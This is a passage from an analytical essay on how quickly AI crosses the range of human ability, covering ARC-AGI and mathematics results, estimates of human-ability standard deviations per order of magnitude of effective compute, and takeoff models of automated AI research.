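The model with four abilities was much better than a single scale at predicting scores it hadn't seen. It also implies that AI passes experts at different times in different abilities. AI passed experts in science first because science rewards breadth. On one hard exam, specialists from the right field got 81 percent, while equally clever people from other fields got 22 percent, slightly worse than guessing. A language model doesn't have to choose a field, so the researchers say this lead reflects recall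 more than the ability to do science.

The ten runs agreed on the four abilities but not on where to place people. Four runs put the human tiers much lower on agentic tasks, so AI would soon pass all of them. Those runs put the tiers higher on fluid intelligence, where the best models would still be below the average person. Both groups of runs fit the scores equally well. Even in the six runs behind the table, the 95 percent intervals for some crossing dates extend to 2035. The forecasts also assume progress continues at its recent pace.

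### Puzzles that need no knowledge

If models' vast knowledge masks weak reasoning, they should fail at unfamiliar problems where knowledge doesn't help. The ARC-AGI tests, which the researcher François Chollet began, consist of such problems. In the newest one, a model must explore a small game-like environment with no instructions, work out the goal and reach it. According to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), human testers could solve every environment when the test came out in March 2026, while the leading models scored under 1 percent.

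Scores rose quickly, but they depend heavily on the software around the model. In the standard setup, a model can carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. Another setup also preserves its earlier reasoning and compresses long histories:

| Date in 2026 | Model | Standard setup | Setup that keeps reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | best available | under 1% | |
| Summer | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | |
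| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

The summer figure comes from The Decoder, which explains that the standard setup discarded the model's reasoning after every action. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* criticises OpenAI for declaring general intelligence based on the higher September score. TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) reports the perfect November score and users' complaints about the model's mistakes. The standard setup is fairer for comparing models, but the one that keeps the reasoning seems fairer to me for comparing models with people, since human players remember their earlier thinking.

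ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* adds that GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96 percent of levels. The model wrote down each environment's rules in its own compact shorthand and used them to plan. Recall does not easily explain this, because the test's designers avoided language and outside knowledge. So by autumn 2026, weak reasoning was no longer a convincing general explanation for the models' slow progress. A person still reaches adulthood with far less experience than any model needs in training.

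The older ARC-AGI-2 shows a similar pattern. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that the winning score in its yearly competition rose from 24.03 percent in 2025 to 91.25 percent in 2026. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that each task was solved by at least two untrained members of the public, but that the average tester gets about 60 percent. In one year, the winning score therefore went from well below the average person's to well above it, though it is still short of what a group of people can do together.

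These results fit the six runs that put AI above the average person on fluid intelligence better than the four that didn't. The evidence isn't conclusive, because GPT-6 Astra appeared days after the researchers wrote up their forecasts and may have been an unusually large step. The results also don't show that the forecast of spring 2027 for experts was too late, because ARC-AGI-3 compares AI with a median tester, and a test that ordinary people can finish can't measure how much better the best people are. For the same reason, AI's quick progress through these puzzles is weak evidence of how wide the range is where people differ most.

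The psychologist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of claims about language models, was impressed too. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) wrote that success on the test does not prove general intelligence, and he expected the model to have plenty of trouble with open-ended real-world tasks. He suspected that it would do best where answers can be checked.

### From the Olympiad to open problems

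Mathematics is such a field, and people differ enormously in their ability at it. On one set of school competition problems, a computer science PhD student who didn't especially like mathematics scored 40 percent and an Olympiad medallist scored 90. On FrontierMath, a much harder test, 40 strong undergraduates and specialists working in teams collectively solved 35 percent of the problems in four and a half hours with internet access.

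One participant in the LessWrong discussion recalled that in December 2024 many people still insisted that language models couldn't reason. In July 2025, two systems based on language models reached gold-medal level at the Olympiad, matching some of the best school students in the world. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 98 percent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath in September 2026 and had already helped to solve long-standing open problems.

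In the same month, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. About 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours, Live Science reported that September. The proof shows that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. In October OpenAI released a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central question about which problems computers can solve even approximately. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof introduces a completely new construction, according to Scott Aaronson's October 2026 post *The Mathocalypse*.

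The first study's central forecast is that AI will match top performers on technical tests in October 2027, and its range begins in May 2027. About a year before that central date, AI solved a mathematics problem that every top human performer had failed to solve. The forecast averages over many subjects, so AI could progress faster in mathematics without making the forecast wrong overall, but the human tiers for mathematics had clearly become useless as a guide.

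The Navier–Stokes result is less clear evidence about the ability of a single system. If all 10,000 agents worked throughout, they put in 880,000 hours, which would take one mathematician 440 years at 2,000 hours a year. A system no better than a good mathematician might achieve a lot with that many hours, though time alone wouldn't guarantee a new idea. Credit is also disputed, because the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing about his unpublished work, which OpenAI denies having seen. The new construction in the second proof is better evidence that AI now has mathematical ideas as good as the best mathematicians'.

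### Which half of the claim survives

AI's record in mathematics supports the claim that there is room above human ability. AI solved problems that the most gifted mathematicians had failed to solve for decades, and nothing suggests that it had to stop at their level. The record doesn't show how much room there is, or whether there is as much in fields where progress depends on slow experiments.

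For the speed of the crossing, a forum reader once turned Yudkowsky's drawing into a prediction that we can check. Suppose that GPT-2, from February 2019, was about as clever as a chimp, and that GPT-4 was above the village idiot. If the second gap is tiny compared with the first, an AI on Einstein's level should have followed GPT-4 within about a year. The reader thought this very unlikely, and it didn't happen. Here are the same two gaps for several choices of the village idiot, with the Navier–Stokes solution of September 2026 as a generous stand-in for Einstein:

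| Model on the village idiot's level | Years since GPT-2 | Years until September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (November 2022) | 3.8 | 3.8 |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 4.1 | 3.5 |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 5.3 | 2.3 |
| o1 (first released in September 2024) | 5.6 | 2.0 |

Even on Yudkowsky's dating, the second gap took more than a third as long as the first. Progress had also sped up. If reasoning models improve two to three times as fast as their predecessors, their two years of progress equal four to six years at the earlier pace, about as long as the step from GPT-2 to o1 took. Treating GPT-2 as the chimp is arbitrary, and if the true starting point were lower, the second gap would be smaller relative to the first. But none of the choices in the table puts the village idiot and Einstein at almost the same point.

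The crossing was also far faster than in most of the games critics had used as evidence. Chess programs spent 49 years in the human range, while language models went from the level of weak students to open problems in mathematics in at most a few years. Grace expected a general AI to pass people at different skills at different times, and it did. She also expected each skill to take a couple of decades, but mathematics took far less. Nobody yet knows the full crossing time for long practical tasks, because the best models had only just matched skilled generalists at them in August 2026.

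The record refutes the prediction that language models would cross the human range in days or weeks, but it is compatible with the weaker claim that AI crosses that range in a small part of its history. Even so, the short crossing time doesn't show that the range is narrow, because companies were spending unprecedented amounts of money and computing power on these models during those years.

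## The width of the human range in computing power

How long AI takes to cross the human range depends on how much developers spend as well as on how wide the range is. To separate the two, some forecasters measure the range in effective compute instead of years. They ask how many SDs of human ability an AI gains when its effective compute grows by one order of magnitude, or tenfold. The width then follows by division:

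width in orders of magnitude = distance in SDs / SDs gained per order of magnitude.

If each tenfold increase in effective compute raises an AI's ability by 1 standard deviation (SD) of human ability, the AI needs 100,000 times as much compute to climb five SDs. If each tenfold increase raises it by 5 SDs, the AI needs only ten times as much, and the human range is narrow in a sense that matters to a developer.

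Ryan Greenblatt compares several such estimates, which run from about 1 to 6, in an essay for Redwood Research. He uses 1.2, with what he calls huge error bars. He assumes that the same tenfold increase also lets a developer run three times as many copies of the AI at 1.25 times the speed, so ability might rise somewhat more if the whole increase went into it.

### Exams, Go and brains

The lowest estimate comes from exams, where the spread of human scores is known. Greenblatt converted the percentiles of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 among human test-takers into SDs and took the difference. GPT-4 was ahead by 0.5 SDs on the SAT (US college admission), 1.2 on the LSAT (law school), 1.0 on the math part of the GRE (graduate school), 1.4 on its verbal part, and 1.9 on a school calculus exam, an average of 1.2. GPT-4 had perhaps 10 to 30 times the effective compute of GPT-3.5, or 1 to 1.5 orders of magnitude,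 which gives 0.8 to 1.2 SDs per order of magnitude.

These models date from 2022 and 2023, and the result on one exam was almost four times the result on another, but results from later models are similar. OpenAI's o1-preview, o1 and o3 each did about 1 SD better than its predecessor in programming contests and in an American school mathematics competition. OpenAI said that o3 used ten times as much compute as o1. Greenblatt applies that factor to reinforcement learning only. If reinforcement learning was a small part of total compute, total effective compute grew less than tenfold, and the true figure is above 1 SD per tenfold increase.

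Go gives a higher estimate. AlphaGo Zero passed the top thousand or so human players while its total training time grew less than threefold. Assuming a field of 100,000 Go players, that is a gain of 1.9 SDs over 0.43 orders of magnitude of training time, or a little over 4 SDs per order of magnitude. Greenblatt estimates 2 to 4, since a single training run can make progress look too fast. He also thinks the figure might be closer to 1 for a program that didn't search through possible moves while playing.

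The highest estimate comes from extrapolating the correlation between brain volume and IQ to a brain ten times the average size, as in the earlier calculation. Greenblatt takes one SD of brain size to be 12 percent and the correlation to be 0.3. Such a brain is then ln(10) / ln(1.12) ≈ 20 SDs above average, which corresponds to 20 × 0.3 = 6 SDs of IQ.

One difficulty is deciding what a tenfold larger brain corresponds to in AI. Developers usually enlarge a model and its training data together, so ten times the training compute produces a model only about three times as large. If brain size corresponds to model size, the estimate falls to 3 SDs. It also falls if large brains have disproportionately many connections between neurons. If a brain that is 12 percent larger has 25 percent more connections, and computing power depends on the connections, then a tenfold increase in computing power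 is only 10 SDs of brain size, and the estimate is again 3 SDs. Greenblatt gives 5 SDs for an intermediate case with 19 percent more connections, but his own method gives 4.

A brain ten times as large also does ten times as much computing whenever it thinks, while an AI trained with ten times the compute takes only about three times as much compute to run. Part of the larger brain's advantage may therefore come from the extra computing it does while thinking rather than from having learned more. The correlation between brain size and intelligence may also mislead, partly because of ageing and partly because people with fewer harmful mutations may have brains that are both larger and better. In one respect, the comparison understates the gain from scaling up AI, because a person with a large brain gets no more experience than anybody else, whereas an AI developer can add data as well as size.

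All these corrections start from an extrapolation far beyond any measured brain. The exam estimate has the advantage of using actual AI models within the human range. Greenblatt gives more weight to AI's record, but the brain estimate raises his best guess somewhat. He expects AI to move closer to the brain's rate as it becomes clearly superhuman. The forum post that equated IQ with the logarithm of effective compute falls between these estimates, at 3 SDs per order of magnitude (90 IQ points over two orders of magnitude).

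### Counting ranks instead

Greenblatt also tried a simpler rule, in which each tenfold increase in effective compute improves an AI's rank in a profession twentyfold. An AI that ranked 2,000th would rank 100th after one such increase and 5th after two. To extend the ranking past first place, he imagines many Earths, each with its own professionals. An AI that improves its rank tenfold from first place is as good as the best professional across ten Earths.

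He applies the rule only to the top quarter or so of a profession. Here is an AI that starts at that point in a profession of 2 million people, under each rule:

| Orders of magnitude added | 1.2 SDs each | Twentyfold in rank each |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 500,000th | 500,000th |
| 1 | 61,000th | 25,000th |
| 2 | 2,100th | 1,250th |
| 3 | 19th | 63rd |
| 4 | best on about 23 Earths | 3rd |
| 5 | best on about 40,000 Earths | best on about 6 Earths |

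The rank rule places the AI above more people at first, but the SD rule overtakes it among the best few hundred people, because each further SD on a bell curve takes the AI past a larger fraction of those still ahead of it. If *c* is the number of orders of magnitude added, the share of people still better than the AI shrinks like 10^(−*ac*) under the rank rule, where *a* is about 1.3. Under the SD rule it shrinks roughly like 10^(−(*bc*)²), where *b* is a different constant.

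Greenblatt prefers the SD rule overall but thinks the rank rule may fit better around the level of the best humans, because AI has historically taken longer to pass them than the SD rule would predict. Going from 1,000th place to first takes 1.3 orders of magnitude under the SD rule and 2.3 under the rank rule.

Above the human range, he thinks the rank rule predicts progress that is much too slow. Under the rule, going from the best player on one Earth to the best on a billion takes almost 7 orders of magnitude more effective compute. He estimates that the best Go program anyone could train today, with 10^25 calculations, would have 3 to 8 orders of magnitude more effective compute than the first programs to beat the best human. He thinks it would easily beat the best player from a billion Earths, and that perhaps no number of Earths would produce a person who could compete with it.

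The main advantage of measuring the range in effective compute is that relabelling abilities would not change how much an AI needs to get from Ben's level to Anna's. It would change Greenblatt's SDs, which he gets from percentiles.

### From computing power to years

The distance from the median to the best of 2 million professionals is about 5 SDs. At 1.2 SDs per order of magnitude, an AI needs 4.2 orders of magnitude to cover it, or about 15,000 times as much effective compute. Greenblatt puts recent growth at about fifteenfold a year, which is 1.2 orders of magnitude, so the crossing takes

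5 / (1.2 × 1.2) ≈ 3.5 years.

If each order of magnitude were worth 5 SDs, the same crossing would take ten months. The full human range is wider, because it extends far below the median professional. Starting from 3 SDs below the median, the distance is 8 SDs, which would take 5.6 years to cross at the earlier, lower value and 16 months at 5 SDs per order of magnitude.

Recent history fits the slower figure better. On the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's scale, models passed the average person in late 2022. At 5 SDs per order of magnitude, they would have passed nearly everyone on technical tests by about 2024, but in 2026 the Lab expected them not to match top performers until October 2027. This evidence covers only language models of those years, and a different kind of AI might gain more from the same increase in computing power.

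The pace of effective compute is also uncertain. The same distance of 5 SDs takes very different times at the rates that different researchers have estimated:

| Growth in effective compute per year | At 1.2 SDs per order of magnitude | At 5 SDs |
|---|---|---|
| 6-fold | 5.4 years | 15 months |
| 10-fold | 4.2 years | 12 months |
| 15-fold | 3.5 years | 10 months |
| 44-fold | 2.5 years | 7 months |

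The tenfold figure appears in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, a 2025 paper by Davidson and Houlden of the research group Forethought, which draws on Epoch AI's data. The sixfold figure, from Ho and colleagues, and the highest rate both cover only better algorithms and leave out growth in computing power. The highest rate comes from one version of the analysis in *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*, a forum post on how quickly the compute needed to match an existing level of ability falls. Matching an old model is probably easier than surpassing the best one, so this rate may overstate how fast the leading models move through the human range.

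The size of an algorithmic improvement can also depend on the size of the training run used to measure it. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a hypothetical example in which a technique makes a small training run 1.1 times as efficient, but makes a run 100,000 times larger four times as efficient. A researcher who tested it only on small runs would conclude that it hardly mattered. Davidson thinks AI companies probably measure their progress every few months, at close to the scale they use, which would keep this error small.

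In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, writes that better algorithms have accounted for most of the recent growth in AI models' ability. He reports that Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models, including some that were the best in the world, with fewer than 10^26 calculations, and that public estimates of their compute have usually been too high.

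Whether those overestimates distort the growth rate depends on how a forecaster uses them. Suppose outsiders believe a new model used ten times the compute of an old one, when it used five times. A forecaster who multiplies the ten by a separately measured gain from algorithms gets twice the true growth in effective compute. But a forecaster who infers the algorithmic gain from the model's performance will underestimate that gain by the same factor, so the two errors cancel.

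Errors can cancel in a similar way in part of the worked example. If Greenblatt overestimated the increase in effective compute between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, his figure for SDs per order of magnitude is too low. But if his estimate of yearly growth in effective compute is too high by the same proportion, the crossing time is still right, since it depends only on SDs per year. Errors in the brain estimate don't cancel this way because that estimate doesn't involve AI models.

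If Kaplan is right that the leading models needed fairly modest training runs, then enormous runs were not the main reason AI crossed the human range. Recent spending may have sped up the crossing mostly by paying for experiments, since companies still needed chips to test new ideas. Kaplan calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

The recent speed-up in AI progress adds to the uncertainty. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that its index of AI ability began rising 90 percent faster in April 2024, and that METR's time horizon began growing 40 percent faster in October 2024. Either effective compute began to grow faster, or each order of magnitude of it began to produce more ability. We can't tell which from the scores alone, so an estimate based on 2023 exams may no longer hold.

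### The human range inside takeoff models

SDs per order of magnitude also matter for what happens after AI has crossed the human range. The most detailed forecast that uses them is the *AI Futures Model* (2025) by the AI Futures Project, the group behind the AI 2027 scenario. It simulates AI research after machines take over first programming and then what the group calls "research taste", the skill of setting directions, selecting experiments and learning from the results.

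The model uses the human range as its unit. A superintelligent AI researcher must exceed a company's best researcher by twice the gap between the best and the median researcher. Artificial superintelligence must meet the same standard at virtually all mental tasks. If the best professional is 5 standard deviations (SDs) above the median, a superintelligence must be 15 SDs above it. Going from the best human to superintelligence would then take 8.3 orders of magnitude more computing power if each order of magnitude adds 1.2 SDs, or two if each adds 5 SDs.

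The simulation also assumes that a researcher at the 99.9th percentile, 3.1 SDs above the median, gets 3.7 times as much value from each experiment as the median researcher. Each SD therefore multiplies research taste by about 1.5.

The evidence for this gap comes mostly from small surveys of researchers. For *Takeoff Forecast*, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) asked eight friends who worked or had worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind how much faster research would go if everyone at the company were as good as its best person rather than its median one. The median answer, collected in late 2024 and early 2025, was 6.25 times. Better choice of experiments accounted for a factor of 3.25, close to the 3.7 in the newer model. Both companies are hypothetical, so these answers are informed guesses.

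Hunter and colleagues' measurements of ordinary workers happen to agree. Their spread for complex jobs implied that the 999th worker in a thousand is 14 times as productive as the second. The median lies halfway between them on a logarithmic scale, so the 999th is √14 ≈ 3.7 times as productive as the median. This is some support for the size of the gap, although output in a complex job is not the same as research taste, and AI companies hire from a much narrower group.

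To see how takeoff depends on all this, suppose AIs have taken over the research and only their taste improves. Better taste raises the efficiency of AI software, and better software produces AIs with better taste, but new ideas also get harder to find. Let *m* be the number of times research taste doubles when effective compute doubles once, and let *β* measure how quickly ideas get harder to find. Each doubling of research speed then takes

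2^(*β*/*m* − 1)

times as long as the one before. If *m* is larger than *β*, the doublings get faster and faster until the software approaches its limits. The AI Futures Project's median values are 0.315 for *β* and 0.248 for *m*, so each doubling takes about 20 percent longer than the last.

Since each SD multiplies taste by about 1.5, we can convert *m* into SDs. The median value corresponds to roughly 1.35 SDs per order of magnitude, not far from Greenblatt's 1.2. If we leave everything else at the median, other values give very different takeoffs:

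| SDs per order of magnitude | Each doubling of research speed, compared with the last |
|---|---|
| 1.2 | 35 percent longer |
| 1.35 | 21 percent longer |
| 1.7 | the same |
| 4 | 33 percent shorter |
| 6 | 39 percent shorter |

The difference between 1.2 and 1.7 SDs is well within Greenblatt's error bars, but it determines whether research taste alone can produce an accelerating takeoff. Taste alone does so in 38 percent of the AI Futures Project's simulations. The group estimated how quickly AI gains taste from how quickly AI had moved through the human range on various measures. The more effective compute AI needed to cross that range, the slower the takeoff the model predicts.

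In this model, larger differences in what researchers achieve make the takeoff faster, and only a human range that takes a lot of effective compute to cross makes it slower. If the best researchers were ten times as good as the median instead of 3.7 times, each SD would be worth more, and at 1.35 SDs per order of magnitude each doubling would take 18 percent less time than the last. Grace and Alexander, by contrast, took large differences between people as a reason to expect AI to spend a long time in the human range.

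The model also includes growth in computing power and better programming, so takeoff can be quick even if research taste does not accelerate by itself. In the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland gives a median of two years from fully automated programming to superintelligence, but about a 20 percent chance of it taking ten years or more.

Forethought's paper uses Greenblatt's rank rule instead. Davidson and Houlden suppose that the median technical employee of a leading AI company is the 1,000th best in the world, so the gap to the best is a factor of 1,000 in rank. Six orders of magnitude of effective compute improve an AI's rank by a factor of about 10^8, or 2.7 such gaps. Under the SD rule, in a field of 2 million people, the gap between 1,000th and first is only 1.6 SDs, and the same increase in compute equals 7.2 SDs, or 4.5 gaps. The choice of rule determines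 whether the resulting AI is moderately or enormously better than the best person, and measurements within the human range cannot show which is correct.

Davidson and Houlden don't base their main forecast on this conversion. They think that, with computing power held constant, there is about a 60 percent chance that automated research would fit more than three years of AI progress into one year, and about a 20 percent chance that it would fit in more than ten years of progress. They describe the model as a back-of-the-envelope calculation.

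METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) manages without ranking researchers at all. It assumes that the share of AI research tasks that machines can do, *f*, follows an S-shaped curve as effective compute grows:

*f* = 1 / (1 + (*E*/*CS*)^*v*).

Here *C* is computing power, *S* is the efficiency of the algorithms, and *E* is the effective compute at which machines can do half the tasks. The steepness *v* sets the width of the transition. If *v* is 1, going from 10 to 90 percent of tasks takes 81 times as much effective compute, and if *v* is one half, it takes about 6,600 times as much. Using the model doesn't require estimating how far apart people are, but it does require assuming how much effective compute separates a machine that can do a little of the work from one that can do nearly all of it.

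### Nine SDs above the median

If the best researcher at a company is 3.1 SDs above the median, the AI Futures Project's superintelligent AI researcher is 9.3 SDs above it. If research taste rises 3.7-fold for every 3.1 SDs, this AI's taste is 3.7³, or about 50, times the median researcher's. No data exist at that level. On a bell curve, about one person in nine billion billion is at least 9 SDs above the median, or about one in the combined population of a billion Earths.

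A later set of 12 survey answers suggested that each SD is worth about as much between the 90th percentile and the top as between the median and the top. That supports a constant factor per SD up to the best researchers, but the answers don't cover the next 6 SDs. Returns could shrink soon after the human range ends, for example if the best researchers already choose nearly the best experiments available. They could also grow, since the first AI to surpass everyone could find ideas that no human had been able to find. Go programs kept improving far beyond human level, but Go has fixed rules and a clear winner, and a program can play millions of games against itself, while someone choosing experiments has to wait for each result.

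The AI Futures Model does put a ceiling on research taste, but its height is again a judgement. In their 2025 forecast, Kokotajlo and Lifland guessed that the best possible AI would be at least 1,000 times better than the top humans at choosing experiments, because they saw no sharply diminishing returns among the best researchers and no reason to think humans are near the limit. At a factor of 1.5 per SD, that ceiling is at least 16 SDs above the best researcher, more than five times the distance between the median and the best researcher.
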